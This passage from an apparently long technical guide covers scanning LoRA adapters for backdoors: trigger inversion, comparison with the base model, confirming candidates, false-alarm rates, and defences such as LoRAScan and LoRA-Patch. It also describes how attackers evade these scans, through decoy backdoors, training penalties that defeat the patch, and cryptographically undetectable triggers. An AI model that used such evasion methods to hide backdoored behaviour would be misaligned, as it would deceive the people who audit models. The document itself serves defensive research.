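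The weights can still reveal a payload that the outputs hide. The ranking in the previous section used the matrices that take in a layer's input. This one uses the matrices that Petrowitsch and colleagues call writers, which add the layer's result to the vector passed to the next layer. The scanner takes the strongest output directions of each writer's change and translates them into tokens with a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final layer. Each base model needs its own translation matrices, fitted once, but the scan itself doesn't run the suspect. On the hidden versions, this method ranked "hate" 3rd, whale words 1st and 3rd, and the words about Musk 1st. In the controls, none of these ranked above 730th. For the LoRA version of BadMagic, it ranked refusal words 1st, but it also ranked them 2nd in the control, so it had detected a change in refusals rather than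 the backdoor.

This method can miss backdoors in adapters that change only matrices that read a layer's input. The LoRA version of the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor was such an adapter, and its best whale word ranked 261st with this method but 1st with Diff Mining. Honest adapters often have the same form, since many developers apply LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, which both read the layer's input. The scanner can tell from the adapter file which matrices an update changes. If none of them write a layer's output, this way of decoding the weights has nothing to decode.

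## Optimising an input that separates the two models

A vocabulary sweep can't cover phrases, and an attacker can train an adapter so that it doesn't reveal its payload words on ordinary text. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger directly, starting from an arbitrary string and changing it a little at a time, keeping the changes that shift the suspect model's output most. Each step builds on the last, so the search tests only a tiny fraction of the possible phrases. It can work only if a partly correct trigger shifts the output more than a wrong one.

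### Inversion on images

The idea comes from image classifiers. Neural Cleanse (2019) supposes that an attacker has taught a classifier to give one label to any image that carries a small patch, such as a sticker on a road sign. It takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to that label. A patch consists of a pattern s, which holds the new pixels, and a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel:

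x′ = m ⊙ s + (1 − m) ⊙ x

Here x is the original image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search adjusts m and s together to bring the classifier's outputs closer to the target label, while penalising large masks. For an ordinary label, the patch has to cover much of the image because it must supply all the evidence for that label, but for a backdoored label, a patch about the size of the sticker is enough. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the classifier may have a backdoor.

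Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, write the same search in a form that fits any input. With small changes of notation, it is

z* = argmin over z of the average of L( M(x with z), y )

where z is the candidate trigger, M is the suspect, y is the target answer, and L is a loss that falls as the suspect's answer gets closer to y.

### What goes wrong with text

A search over images can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most, because a pixel can get slightly brighter. Tokens are discrete, and none lies halfway between "RFC" and "ISO". A scanner can still follow the gradient by treating the trigger as a free vector in embedding space, often called a soft token, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any real token.

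The backdoor's target answer is also unknown. Neural Cleanse can try every label because a classifier has a short list of them, but a chat model can reply with any text. Li and colleagues restrict their method, CSO-LLM, to classifiers with a fixed set of one-token answers and describe arbitrary text as a much more ambitious goal for later work. BAIT, a standalone scanner, avoids the problem by reconstructing the target text first.

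As in the vocabulary sweep, the trigger's position may be unknown. The scanner can insert each candidate at several places and average the scores, but this takes more compute and dilutes the signal.

Zhang and colleagues avoid gradients by having a large language model propose triggers. The model reads some training data, guesses a pattern, inserts it into clean texts, and revises the guess according to how the suspect's answers change. In one example it identified the trigger as the letters "cf". A scanner can't copy this directly, because the first guess came from the poisoned training set, and the suspects were versions of BERT, an older, smaller language model. But a scanner could still have a language model propose natural phrases and revise them using the divergence between suspect and base as feedback.

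### One step of a gradient-guided search

The usual compromise is to let the gradient suggest swaps and then test the suggestions with real tokens. One of the baselines that Li and colleagues ran, a 2019 method called UAT (universal adversarial triggers), picks tokens this way. Suppose the current candidate has k tokens z₁ to z_k, and S is the score to maximise, such as the average shift of the logit gap towards BENIGN. One step of a typical search goes as follows:

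1. Insert the candidate into every carrier prompt, run the suspect, and compute S.
2. Work backwards through the model to get g_j, the gradient of S with respect to the embedding of the token at position j, for every position.
3. For every token v in the vocabulary, estimate the gain from putting v at position j as g_j · (e(v) − e(z_j)), where e(v) is the embedding of v. A single matrix multiplication does this for the whole vocabulary.
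4. Shortlist the few hundred swaps with the largest estimates.
5. Make each of these swaps, run the model on the new string, and measure the real S.
6. Keep the best string if it beats the current one, and go back to step 1.

Step 5 is necessary because the estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, which may not hold for a change as large as swapping one token for another. The following invented example uses two-dimensional embeddings and a gradient of (2, −1).

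| New token | Embedding minus the current token's | Estimated gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| RFC | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| section | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| whale | (−0.3, 0.5) | −1.1 | not tested |

The gradient estimate ranks "invoice" first, but "RFC" is far better when measured. The estimate only had to be accurate enough to put "RFC" on the shortlist.

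A 100-step search with 16 carriers and 500 swaps per step takes 800,000 short runs, plus 1,600 runs with a backward pass. That is nearly four times the size of the single-token sweep by Petrowitsch and colleagues, but the search can build strings of any length. The software also has to support backward passes. Lelle gave up on gradients because the fast inference code he used didn't produce stable ones.

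### Subtracting the base's reaction

So far the search uses only the suspect, and it will happily settle on any string that disrupts language models in general. Adding the base model penalises such strings. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, give a formula for this in an appendix on defences. They study retrievers, models that turn a question into a vector R and return the documents whose vectors lie closest. For a question x and a soft token u placed in front of it, they measure how far the vector moves:

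D(x, u) = 1 − cos( R(x), R(u followed by x) )

D is 0 if the direction of the vector stays the same and 2 if it reverses. They compute D for the suspect and for a clean reference, and minimise

L(u) = −average over x of [ D_suspect(x, u) − α D_clean(x, u) ] + 0.01 Ω(u)

with α = 0.5. The last term penalises a soft token that is much longer or shorter than a typical embedding, since an extreme vector could upset any model. The formula needs no target answer, because it rewards any change at all.

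The table applies the bracketed part to three strings, with invented values of D.

| String | Suspect's D | Base's D | Score without the base | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted characters | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| The trigger | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| A long unrelated paragraph | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

When the score ignores the base, the trigger ranks last. At α = 0.5 it scores higher than the corrupted characters but still slightly lower than the unrelated paragraph, because a string that affects both models equally keeps half its score. The two reactions cancel fully only at α = 1. But a high weight can also lower a real trigger's score, because the trigger may affect the base too. If the trigger were a ten-word phrase with a D of 0.40 on the base, its score at α = 1 would drop to 0.20. So it makes sense to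 run the search at more than one weight.

The formula measures how much each model's output changes, but not what it changes to. If a string switches the suspect from INJECTION to BENIGN and the base from INJECTION to a chatty reply, both outputs change a lot, so the base term cancels much of the score. Maximising the KL divergence between the two models on the same input would catch this case. But on a general chat prompt, the search could then find a string like "classify this message", which only triggers the adapter's declared task. This is less likely when the carriers already belong to that task.

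Including the base model roughly doubles the computation, because both models have to run in steps 1, 2 and 5. The scanner can't save the base model's outputs and reuse them for the next adapter, as it could in a sweep, because each search tests different strings.

### False triggers with and without the base

The base term lowers the scores of strings that disrupt any model, such as corrupted text, jailbreaks that already work on the base, and instructions like "Respond Spanish:". It also lowers the scores of words that carry the target meaning, such as "magnificent" in a film review. If the base can't do the task in the required format, though, it barely reacts to such a word, and the word keeps most of its score.

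The optimiser can still find accidental weaknesses in the adapter, because the base doesn't share them. The random tokens that flipped Hughes and colleagues' safety classifier are one example. A clean adapter trained on a few hundred examples may also have learned that a certain word usually goes with BENIGN, and an optimiser is much better than a fixed list at finding such a word.

Even if the scanner used a clean adapter as the reference, the search could still find weaknesses that come from the random seed of a particular training run. A string with a high score is therefore only a candidate trigger, and the scanner has to confirm it separately.

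### How the retriever defence fared

Xu and colleagues tested their formula on a retriever trained to return irrelevant passages whenever the question contained the word "author". They ran the inversion 200 times, each time on a different random sample of 128 from a set of 1,000 questions, and optimised a single soft token for 120 steps. They scored each of the other 872 questions by how closely any of its tokens matched the recovered vector. The average AUC was 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Only eight of the 1,000 questions contained "author", so each run's AUC depends on very few positive cases.

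The search ranks questions, and its scores come only from backdoored retrievers. There is therefore no false-alarm rate for models, and the result doesn't show that the search can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The experiment also didn't include a version without the base term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

An attacker can weaken the defence without knowing anything about it. Xu and colleagues planted a second, decoy backdoor in the same retriever and then trained the decoy away, without using a detector. The defence's average AUC fell to 0.72, while the original backdoor worked about as well as before. Tripling the planting steps and doubling the removal steps hid the original backdoor less well, with an AUC of 0.83, so the attacker has to get the amount of training right.

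### CSO-LLM: recovering triggers without a reference

Li and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on whether searches of this kind recover real triggers from LoRA adapters. They had no clean reference, so they needed another way to get rid of words like "magnificent". Their score for a candidate z and target label t is

J(z) = M(z) + λ C(z)

and lower is better. M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it falls to −1 when z flips every example with full confidence. C is the penalty. It takes the change that z causes in one of the model's middle layers and computes its cosine with the direction from ordinary examples of the correct label to ordinary examples of the target label. "Effective" moves a bad review in much the same direction as real praise does, and gets a large penalty. "Seriously", a word from the trigger phrase, gets a small one,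 because it flips the label by a different route.

On the film-review model from the section on vocabulary sweeps, the penalty raised "seriously" from 830th place to 2nd and dropped "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th. The search then keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding all the other tokens, one at a time, to each of them in every order, and keeps the 20 best results. It repeats this until the score stops improving.

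The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B with rank-8 LoRA adapters and ten poisoned models per trigger. It shows how many of the trigger's tokens appeared in the recovered string. The phrase "Tell me seriously" has three tokens, so the maximum over ten models is 30. The short trigger is the rare token "mb". In the second task, the model sorts questions into seven topics. Times are for one model on the film-review task.

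| Method | Reviews, phrase | Reviews, "mb" | Topics, phrase | Topics, "mb" | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, token by token | 30/30 | 10/10 | 29/30 | 10/10 | 1,400 |
| Same search, no penalty | 1/30 | 1/10 | 9/30 | 10/10 | not given |
| UAT (gradient-guided swaps) | 1/30 | 8/10 | 0/30 | 0/10 | 75 |
| PICCOLO (soft tokens) | 2/30 | not tested | 1/30 | not tested | 60 |
| DBS (blends of tokens) | 0/30 | 0/10 | 3/30 | 0/10 | 8 |
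| GBDA (blends of tokens) | 0/30 | 1/10 | 0/30 | 0/10 | 20 |

These settings use the higher poisoning rate and wrongly labelled poison, which is how Lelle poisoned his adapters. The exact counts may be unreliable, because the rows for the search without the penalty are identical in several of the paper's tables that cover different models or datasets, which looks like a copying mistake. The gap between CSO and the other methods is far too wide to result from such a mistake.

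UAT, the plain gradient-guided search, recovered almost none of the phrase. This is discouraging for the procedure in the previous sections because UAT is the closest match to it, although UAT had no base term to discount the words of praise. A base term might also replace Li and colleagues' penalty and require less computation, but nobody tried this in these experiments.

A search can detect a backdoor without recovering the trigger. PICCOLO flagged nine of the ten review models with the phrase trigger and none of the ten clean ones, although it recovered only two of the 30 tokens. On the topic task it flagged five. The soft-token version of CSO took 20 minutes per model and flagged all ten backdoored review models and one clean one. A scanner could run this version first, then run the 23-hour search only on the models it flags.

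The search is slow because it sweeps the vocabulary many times. With two labels, reaching a three-token string takes the equivalent of about 200 sweeps, and a ten-token string would take more than ten times as many. Li and colleagues also limited the vocabulary to about 58,000 English tokens, so the search could not find a trigger in another script.

Attackers can exploit the penalty by choosing words that already mean the target label. With the trigger "fabulous magnificent", CSO detected none of ten backdoored models. However, the backdoor was no longer secret, because 20 other words of praise also flipped the label, at a median rate of 42%. Comparing the suspect with the base might help. If the base still classifies a bad review as bad when it ends in "outstanding", the suspect's much larger response would stand out.

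Li and colleagues remark that someone who has a clean model for the task could just use it. This is a fair objection to scans that need a clean adapter for the same task. It applies less to scans that use the base model, because the scanner already has that model and it usually does the task worse than the adapter.

### Lelle's six-adapter test

Lelle also tried a search as a rough stand-in for Neural Cleanse. It generates 64 random six-token prefixes, scores each by the average gap between the BENIGN and INJECTION logits on 16 injections, and then improves the best one over four rounds by swapping in single tokens from a pool of 256. The search uses no gradients, and the score has no term for the base model. The best prefix's score and the share of injections that prefix flipped each separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones with an AUC of 1.000.

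With three adapters in each group, a score unrelated to poisoning would rank all the poisoned ones highest once in 20 tries, so the result is weak. Lelle calls it a smoke test on the easiest cases and says a comparison on all 34 adapters is under way. He also calls the poisoned adapters saturated, meaning that the trigger nearly always works, but this conflicts with his statement that they had 15 poisoned examples, because his own sweep found 31% attack success at that count. If the count is right, the test was harder than he says.

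The search probably didn't find the trigger. If it sampled tokens at random, it tried at most about 1,400 from a vocabulary of about 150,000, so it had roughly a 1% chance of trying "RFC". It more likely picked up a general weakening of the INJECTION label in the poisoned adapters. That could still be useful as an alarm, but a poorly trained clean adapter might show the same weakness.

### Comparing two untrusted models

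*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for inputs that separate two models when neither is known to be clean. The user pays two independent companies to each train a model for the same task. The user then optimises a patch, with a mask and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse, to push one model strongly towards a single output and increase the difference between the two models' internal representations.

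To measure the second effect they use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For n inputs, the scanner builds an n × n table K₁ of how similar each pair of inputs looks inside the first model, and another, K₂, for the second model. After centring both tables, it computes

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / ( ‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖ )

where tr adds up the diagonal. The value is 1 when the two tables match up to scale. Because it compares tables of similarities instead of raw activations, it works even if the models have different architectures. A suspect and its base share an architecture, so a scanner of adapters can compare activations directly and doesn't need CKA.

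Wang and colleagues report detection gains of 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9% over the best earlier methods on three kinds of training. The 11.9% gain is for models that generate text, including some that take images as input. But the trigger is always an image patch, so the search never involves optimising over discrete tokens. They also test how a suspected trigger responds to fine-tuning, and say this greatly reduces false alarms from accidental weaknesses.

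The approach could also be used to scan an adapter that has no clean counterpart. A defender could download another adapter for the same task from a different publisher and search for inputs that separate the two. The effects of the declared task would largely cancel, even if neither adapter is trustworthy. This fails if both contain the same backdoor, and on a public hub one attacker can publish two adapters under different names. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the detection works, which is optimistic for a published method.

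### Newer work on adapters

*TokenScanner* (2026) scans LoRA adapters for text-to-image models using the base model, but without optimising an input. For adapters that change the text encoder, it puts each vocabulary token into a fixed template and compares the token's embedding with and without the adapter. The trigger's embedding should shift more than those of unrelated tokens. The reasoning is similar to that behind the reader-weight ranking of Petrowitsch and colleagues, and the method has the same limits.

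None of these experiments tested a search with a base term on a language-model adapter. Xu and colleagues used a base term but tested retrievers. Li and colleagues tested language-model adapters without a reference model, and Lelle's search used neither a base term nor gradients.

### What a failed search looks like

Sometimes the score barely improves, even in a long search. The adapter may be clean, or the trigger may work only as a whole phrase, so that no partial version raises the score. The choice of score can also be part of the problem. If the suspect gives BENIGN a probability of 0.001, a swap that raises the logit gap by 1 raises the probability only to 0.0027, which is easy to miss. Scoring the logit gap directly avoids this, but it doesn't help if no swap changes the gap.

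A scanner can test its search by planting a backdoor of its own. Li and colleagues fine-tune copies of the suspect, some of them with the made-up trigger "nb cf", and use these to choose the layer and the weight λ. The same copies would also test the search's sensitivity. If the search can't recover "nb cf" from a copy, a flat result on the original is little evidence that it is clean. Recovering the trigger is only mildly reassuring, since two tokens are much easier to find than a sentence.

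Other searches find nonsense strings that score well. In Li and colleagues' poisoned review model, the best scores without the penalty came from strings such as "rolls deeply eficient" (M = −0.9990, where lower is better). The real trigger scored −0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd. In a cleanly trained model, the best string, "infectious thoroughly incontournable", scored −0.9967, which is better than the real trigger's score in the poisoned model. A near-perfect score is therefore not evidence of a backdoor by itself.

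The nonsense strings can still contain a clue, but only a comparison between the two models shows which word matters. "Seriously" and "rivet" each appeared in five of the poisoned model's top 20 strings. In the clean model, "rivet" ranked fourth among single tokens, while "seriously" appeared in none of the top 20 strings.

A search may also give a different answer each time it restarts. Xu and colleagues' results varied widely for another backdoor, which always retrieves one particular document. The average AUC over 200 runs was 0.64, but the average distance from 0.5, in either direction, was 0.25. At least a tenth of the runs must therefore have scored below 0.5, meaning that the recovered vector pointed away from the trigger. A single run could have given a very good answer or a misleading one.

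The scanner should run the search at least ten times, with different starting strings and carriers, and count how often each token appears in the results. It should then repeat this with the roles reversed, looking for strings that change the base model's behaviour but not the suspect's. The reversed runs give a rough estimate of how often tokens recur when there is no trigger to find. A token that recurs far more often in the forward runs is worth testing as a possible trigger.

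## Deciding whether a divergence is a backdoor

A list, sweep or search always ranks some string first, even when the adapter is clean. The scanner still has to check whether that string triggers a particular behavior, and whether the adapter's maker had a legitimate reason to train in that behavior.

### Confirming a candidate

The first step is to repeat the test on prompts that were not used in the search. If a clean classifier mislabels 2% of injections at random, whatever phrase comes first, a given phrase has about a 0.13% chance of flipping six or more out of 60. A sweep over 72,558 tokens would then find about 90 such tokens by chance. On 60 new injections, these tokens would flip about one each, while a trigger that works half the time would still flip about 30.

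The new prompts should come from a different source if possible. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their BadMagic backdoor on harmful requests from one public collection, StrongREJECT, and tested it on another, AdvBench, where it still worked on most requests.

The scanner should next vary the candidate trigger. Deleting one word at a time shows which words matter, and a nonsense string from an optimiser may shrink to a single token. Rewording the candidate shows whether the suspect model responds to a string or to a meaning. The backdoor about Elon Musk produced negative answers to 97% of prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that Petrowitsch and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Lelle's Llama adapters, by contrast, responded to one opening token. Both were backdoors, so this check helps describe the trigger but doesn't determine whether the divergence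 is a backdoor. The scanner should also test the candidate at the start, middle and end of the message, in the system prompt, and in quoted text such as an email the model has to summarise.

The third check is to run the same inputs through the base model and read both models' answers, because a high divergence score doesn't show which model changed its answer. If only the base model did, as with the French word in the vocabulary sweep, the candidate can be discarded.

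The next step is to run the candidate trigger on clean adapters for the same task. If they react too, the cause is probably something in the ordinary training data. It could also be poison in a public dataset used to train both the suspect and clean adapters, so it is worth searching that dataset for the phrase. The table shows invented flip rates for four candidates on an injection classifier.

| Candidate | Suspect, search prompts | Suspect, fresh prompts | Base | Clean adapter | Likely cause |
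|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 12% | 2% | 3% | 2% | Luck in the search |
| A moderator approved this | 40% | 38% | 45% | 35% | Weakness of the base |
| invoice | 45% | 41% | 5% | 39% | Ordinary task data |
| An RFC citation | 100% | 98% | 5% | 2% | Unexplained so far |

Anyone who types "invoice" gets 41% of injections past the classifier, so a user might reasonably reject the adapter even though the word is not a backdoor in this example.

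### What matched controls add

Matched controls can show how mere familiarity with the candidate phrase affects a model, which a clean adapter can't do because it usually wasn't trained on the phrase. The control for the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor, for example, was trained with the trigger in a fifth of its prompts and learned to answer every prompt normally. TrojAI, a trojan-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used clean models of this kind before Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the idea to comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base.

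Two apparent detections failed this test, and both came from reading weights. One was the refusal words in the LoRA version of BadMagic, which ranked almost as high in the control because both versions were trained on hundreds of refusals. The other was the high rank of the triggers in the reader weights. A weight-based hit should therefore count as confirmed only after the scanner has inserted the candidate into prompts and the answers have changed.

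A scanner can build a matched control only after it has found a candidate trigger. For the running example, it would put the suspected phrase in front of 25 injections, keep their label as INJECTION, add them to clean training data and train an adapter with the usual recipe. If the phrase makes the suspect adapter change its label but not the control, familiarity with the phrase doesn't explain the change. This takes one short training run, or several to rule out a lucky seed.

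Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge one gap in their matched controls. They did not test a benign fine-tune that teaches the same content as the payload, such as a model meant to talk about whales. They expect their methods for finding a payload would rank whale words just as high in such a model as in a backdoored one.

### Switches that the maker intended

Some legitimate adapters are deliberately trained to change their behavior in response to a trigger. A developer might train an adapter to answer in JSON whenever a message begins with "/json", or to speak as a ship's captain when the system prompt names that character. Either adapter would look backdoored on every check so far, because the behavior would repeat on fresh prompts, the base model would barely react to the trigger, and a clean adapter without the feature wouldn't react at all.

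A divergence is much less suspicious if the README describes the command word that triggers it and the effect matches. But an attacker would also write the README, and could describe "expert mode" as a way to get longer answers while also training the adapter to stop refusing requests in that mode. The scanner should therefore test a documented command word for effects that the README doesn't mention, for instance by running several hundred requests that the base model refuses through the adapted model, with and without the command word.

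It is more useful to ask who can use the switch and whom it harms. Whoever deploys the model controls the system prompt, so outsiders can't use a persona that only works from there. They can, however, use a phrase that works inside a user's message or a web page the model reads. In the running example, the switch clearly benefits the people who write the messages, whom the classifier is meant to guard against. No honest purpose requires a phrase that lets them pass an injection off as harmless.

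An undocumented switch with a harmless effect, such as a forgotten test command or an odd behavior learned from the training data, is harder to classify. The checks can establish what the switch does and who can trigger it, which is usually enough to decide whether to use the adapter, even though they can't reveal the maker's intention.

### False alarms and base rates

Choosing an alarm threshold requires knowing how often clean adapters exceed it. Lelle set the thresholds at the highest score among four clean adapters, which are too few to show reliably how a fifth would score. A fifth clean adapter from the same population would have a one in five chance of scoring highest, so the expected false alarm rate is about 20%.

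The rate could also be much worse. If a share f of all clean adapters exceeds the threshold, the chance that four in a row stay below it is (1 − f)⁴. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out at the usual 95% level:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53

So a scanner that raises no false alarms on four clean adapters could still raise them on half of all clean adapters. The table gives the same two figures for larger groups, with the threshold again set at the highest clean score.

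| Clean adapters | Expected false alarm rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

The clean adapters also have to resemble the ones being tested. Lelle warns that clean adapters with other ranks, optimiser settings or training lengths may score higher than the four he used, which would raise the threshold and make the scan miss more of the weak backdoors.

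When few adapters are poisoned, even a low false alarm rate can make many of the alarms false. Suppose a hub scans 1,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, with the 87% detection rate that Lelle measured for the mean attack rate when his list had no RFC phrases. The scan catches 8.7 of the ten on average. The table shows how many of the alarms are real at different false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | False alarms among 990 clean adapters | Share of alarms that are real |
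|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 20% | 198 | 4% |
| 53% | about 520 | 2% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than half of the flagged adapters have a backdoor. The scan is still useful because it narrows 1,000 adapters to about 19, few enough to run the checks above on each one. The hub shouldn't publish accusations based on the first alarm alone.

Both inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The 1% share of poisoned adapters is an assumption, and if only one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned, 8% of alarms would be real. The 87% detection rate comes from 26 of 30 adapters, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%, and all 30 used the same trigger. A lower threshold makes sense for someone choosing a single adapter when others can do the same job, because rejecting a clean one then matters little.

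### What a clean result means

A scan that finds no trigger covers only the inputs and outputs it checked, so the verdict should describe them. For example, "no single Latin-script token, at either end of the message, changed the first word of the answer on three carrier prompts" is much more informative than "no backdoor found".

How much a pass should reassure us depends on the chance that the scan would have caught the backdoor. With the figures above and a 1% false alarm rate, a pass lowers the probability that an adapter is poisoned from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 750. If the attacker chose a trigger that the scan detects only 10% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 1 in 110. Whoever runs the scan doesn't know which case applies, but can get some idea by planting backdoors with different kinds of trigger and measuring how often the scan detects them.

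Running more ordinary prompts doesn't settle whether a divergence is a backdoor. If 1,000 clean prompts produce no bad answers, the rate of bad answers on similar prompts is probably below 0.3%, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time.

Some scans are inconclusive because they find a weak effect that persists on fresh prompts, or because the search also failed to recover a planted trigger. The easiest response is to use another adapter. When there isn't one, two recent defences offer some protection when running the suspect adapter.

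### LoRAScan: rejecting suspicious prompts

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, leave the adapter unchanged and screen each prompt before the model answers. The method uses the vector Ah, the r numbers that the adapter's first matrix produces from a token's internal vector h before B expands them again. Their idea is that a trigger makes this vector unusually large at a few tokens. For each matrix that the adapter modifies, they compute

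s = M ln(1 + M/ā)

where M is the largest size of Ah over the prompt's tokens and ā is the average size. Take a 20-token prompt on which the size is 1 everywhere except for one token at 3. Then M is 3, ā is 1.1 and s is 3.9. If all 20 tokens had size 3, s would be only 2.1, so the score favours a short spike over a general rise.

Setting up the defence takes these steps:

1. Run 40 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and compute s for every modified matrix.
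2. Keep the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least across those prompts. An adapter like Lelle's modifies 196 matrices, so this leaves about ten.
3. For each prompt, express each kept score as a number of standard deviations above its clean mean, and average these numbers.
4. Set the threshold at the median of the 40 averages plus 4.45 times their typical distance from the median, and reject any later prompt that exceeds it.

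Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters, covering five base models, five attacks and three payloads: compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, and negative sentiment. The defence rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of the same number of clean prompts. Its lowest rejection rate on triggered prompts was 94.95%. One attack needs several trigger parts in a fixed order, which a single-token sweep would probably miss. Another plants several independent triggers, so blocking one would leave the rest.

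Choosing the steadiest matrices improved detection considerably. Using a random 5% of the matrices caught 54.94% of triggered prompts, and using all of them caught 81.24%. On data-centre GPUs, screening took about 30 milliseconds per prompt and setup took about 12 seconds per adapter.

The threshold was meant to reject about one clean prompt in 1,000, but the defence rejected 3.41% of them, or about one in 29. At that rate, a service receiving 10,000 honest prompts a day would reject about 340. Forty calibration prompts are too few to estimate such a rare event well, and the clean test prompts may also differ from Alpaca's. Calibrating on several hundred prompts from the declared task would probably help.

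All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the test doesn't show how the defence treats adapters without them. LoRAScan measures what an adapter detects, and the matched controls had learned to detect the trigger without doing anything harmful, so the defence might reject prompts that contain a legitimate command word. All the triggers tested were words or phrases, and a topic trigger, which spreads over many tokens, might cause no spike. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add a training penalty that smooths the spikes, but they did not test this.

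The defence suits the running example well. The classifier guards an application, so rejecting a suspicious message has the same effect as labelling it INJECTION. Rejection stops the attack if the suspicion is correct, and otherwise blocks one legitimate message.

### LoRA-Patch: steering back towards the base

*LoRA-Patch* targets one kind of payload, compliance with harmful requests, and uses the trusted base to correct it. In each of the last eight layers of both models, it computes a refusal direction by subtracting the average internal vector over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones. It then measures how far the suspect's direction has drifted from the base's.

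Let b be the base's direction and c the suspect's, both scaled to length 1. The method removes from c the part that lies along b and rescales the remainder to length 1, giving o. While the model writes its answer, the patch changes the internal vector h in each of those layers to

h + 1.1b + 0.6o

The first added term pushes the model towards refusing as the base would, and the second adjusts that push to the adapted model's geometry. The patch applies to every prompt, so it doesn't depend on the trigger, and it leaves the weights of both the base and the adapter unchanged.

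The experiments used adapters trained on GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test). For GSM8K, 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The table gives attack success before and after the patch, averaged over five attacks.

| Base model | Maths, before | Maths, after | Commonsense, before | Commonsense, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 39% | 74% | 42% |
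| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 50% | 79% | 71% |

Accuracy fell by one to two points on the maths problems and barely changed on CommonsenseQA. Clean maths adapters lost at most 1.7 points. The experiments did not measure whether the patched model refuses more harmless requests, which it might, because the patch pushes it towards refusal on every prompt.

With the patch, the attack still succeeds 40% of the time, and an attacker may be able to retry, so the patch is better seen as one layer of protection. Stronger steering lowered attack success to 10% in one case, but maths accuracy fell by about five points. The choice of layers also matters, since applying the patch to all of them reduced accuracy to zero.

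Attackers can also prepare for the patch. When the training loss included a penalty for moving the refusal direction away from the base model's, the patch reduced attack success by an average of 22% instead of 56%. For the simplest attack, success after patching rose from 21% to 61%. The penalty requires only the public base model and some harmful and harmless prompts, which an adapter's author has.

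Retraining the suspect adapter on clean data is an older alternative, but the two sets of experiments gave conflicting results. Obidov and colleagues found that it cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload from 97% to 9%, though it also changed normal answers. In the *LoRA-Patch* tests on maths adapters, it made almost no difference. Those tests limited retraining to the same small amount of clean data that the patch used, which may explain the conflict.

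## Is the search easier with the base than without it?

In the worst case, having the base does not help a scanner find the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that someone who can query both the original and the backdoored version cannot feasibly find an input on which their outputs differ. Differential probing searches for such inputs.

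### A trigger that no search can find

The construction relies on digital signatures, which software makers use to prove that an update comes from them. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker reads each input as three parts, a message w, a single bit y and a space σ long enough for a signature, and wraps the original classifier h like this:

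h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of w and y
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To use the backdoor, the attacker chooses the answer y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a scanner who found a difference would have forged a signature.

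The theorem assumes that unforgeable signature schemes exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of everyday cryptography depends on such functions. The theorem concerns what an attacker could build, and the backdoors in the earlier sections are far cruder. For example, Lelle's adapters responded to thousands of strings that he never put in the training data.

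Goldwasser and colleagues state that even with a full description of the backdoored model, no one can find an input on which it differs from the original without the key, so a gradient-guided search would fail, as would a vocabulary sweep. But they make no effort to hide the signature check that activates the backdoor, and they concede that someone who reads the model may be able to tell that it has one. A trusted base should help here, because subtracting it leaves only what the adapter's author added. A circuit that verifies signatures would look very odd in an adapter for customer service, and a user could reject the adapter without learning the trigger.

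A different construction in the same paper also hides the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. It applies to small networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a special distribution that contains a secret key. No efficient algorithm can distinguish them from ordinary random numbers unless it can solve a hard lattice problem, the kind on which newer encryption schemes rely. The attacker can leave the training procedure and data unchanged and tamper only with the random number generator.

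Nobody appears to have proved either result for low-rank adapters. The signature check needs its own neurons beside the original network, whereas a LoRA update can only adjust existing matrices, in at most r directions each. An adapter that includes whole retrained layers has more room for such a check. The random-number construction is closer to LoRA, since the matrix A usually starts out random. But training changes A, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in random starting values could survive training.

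### What poisoned data can and cannot install

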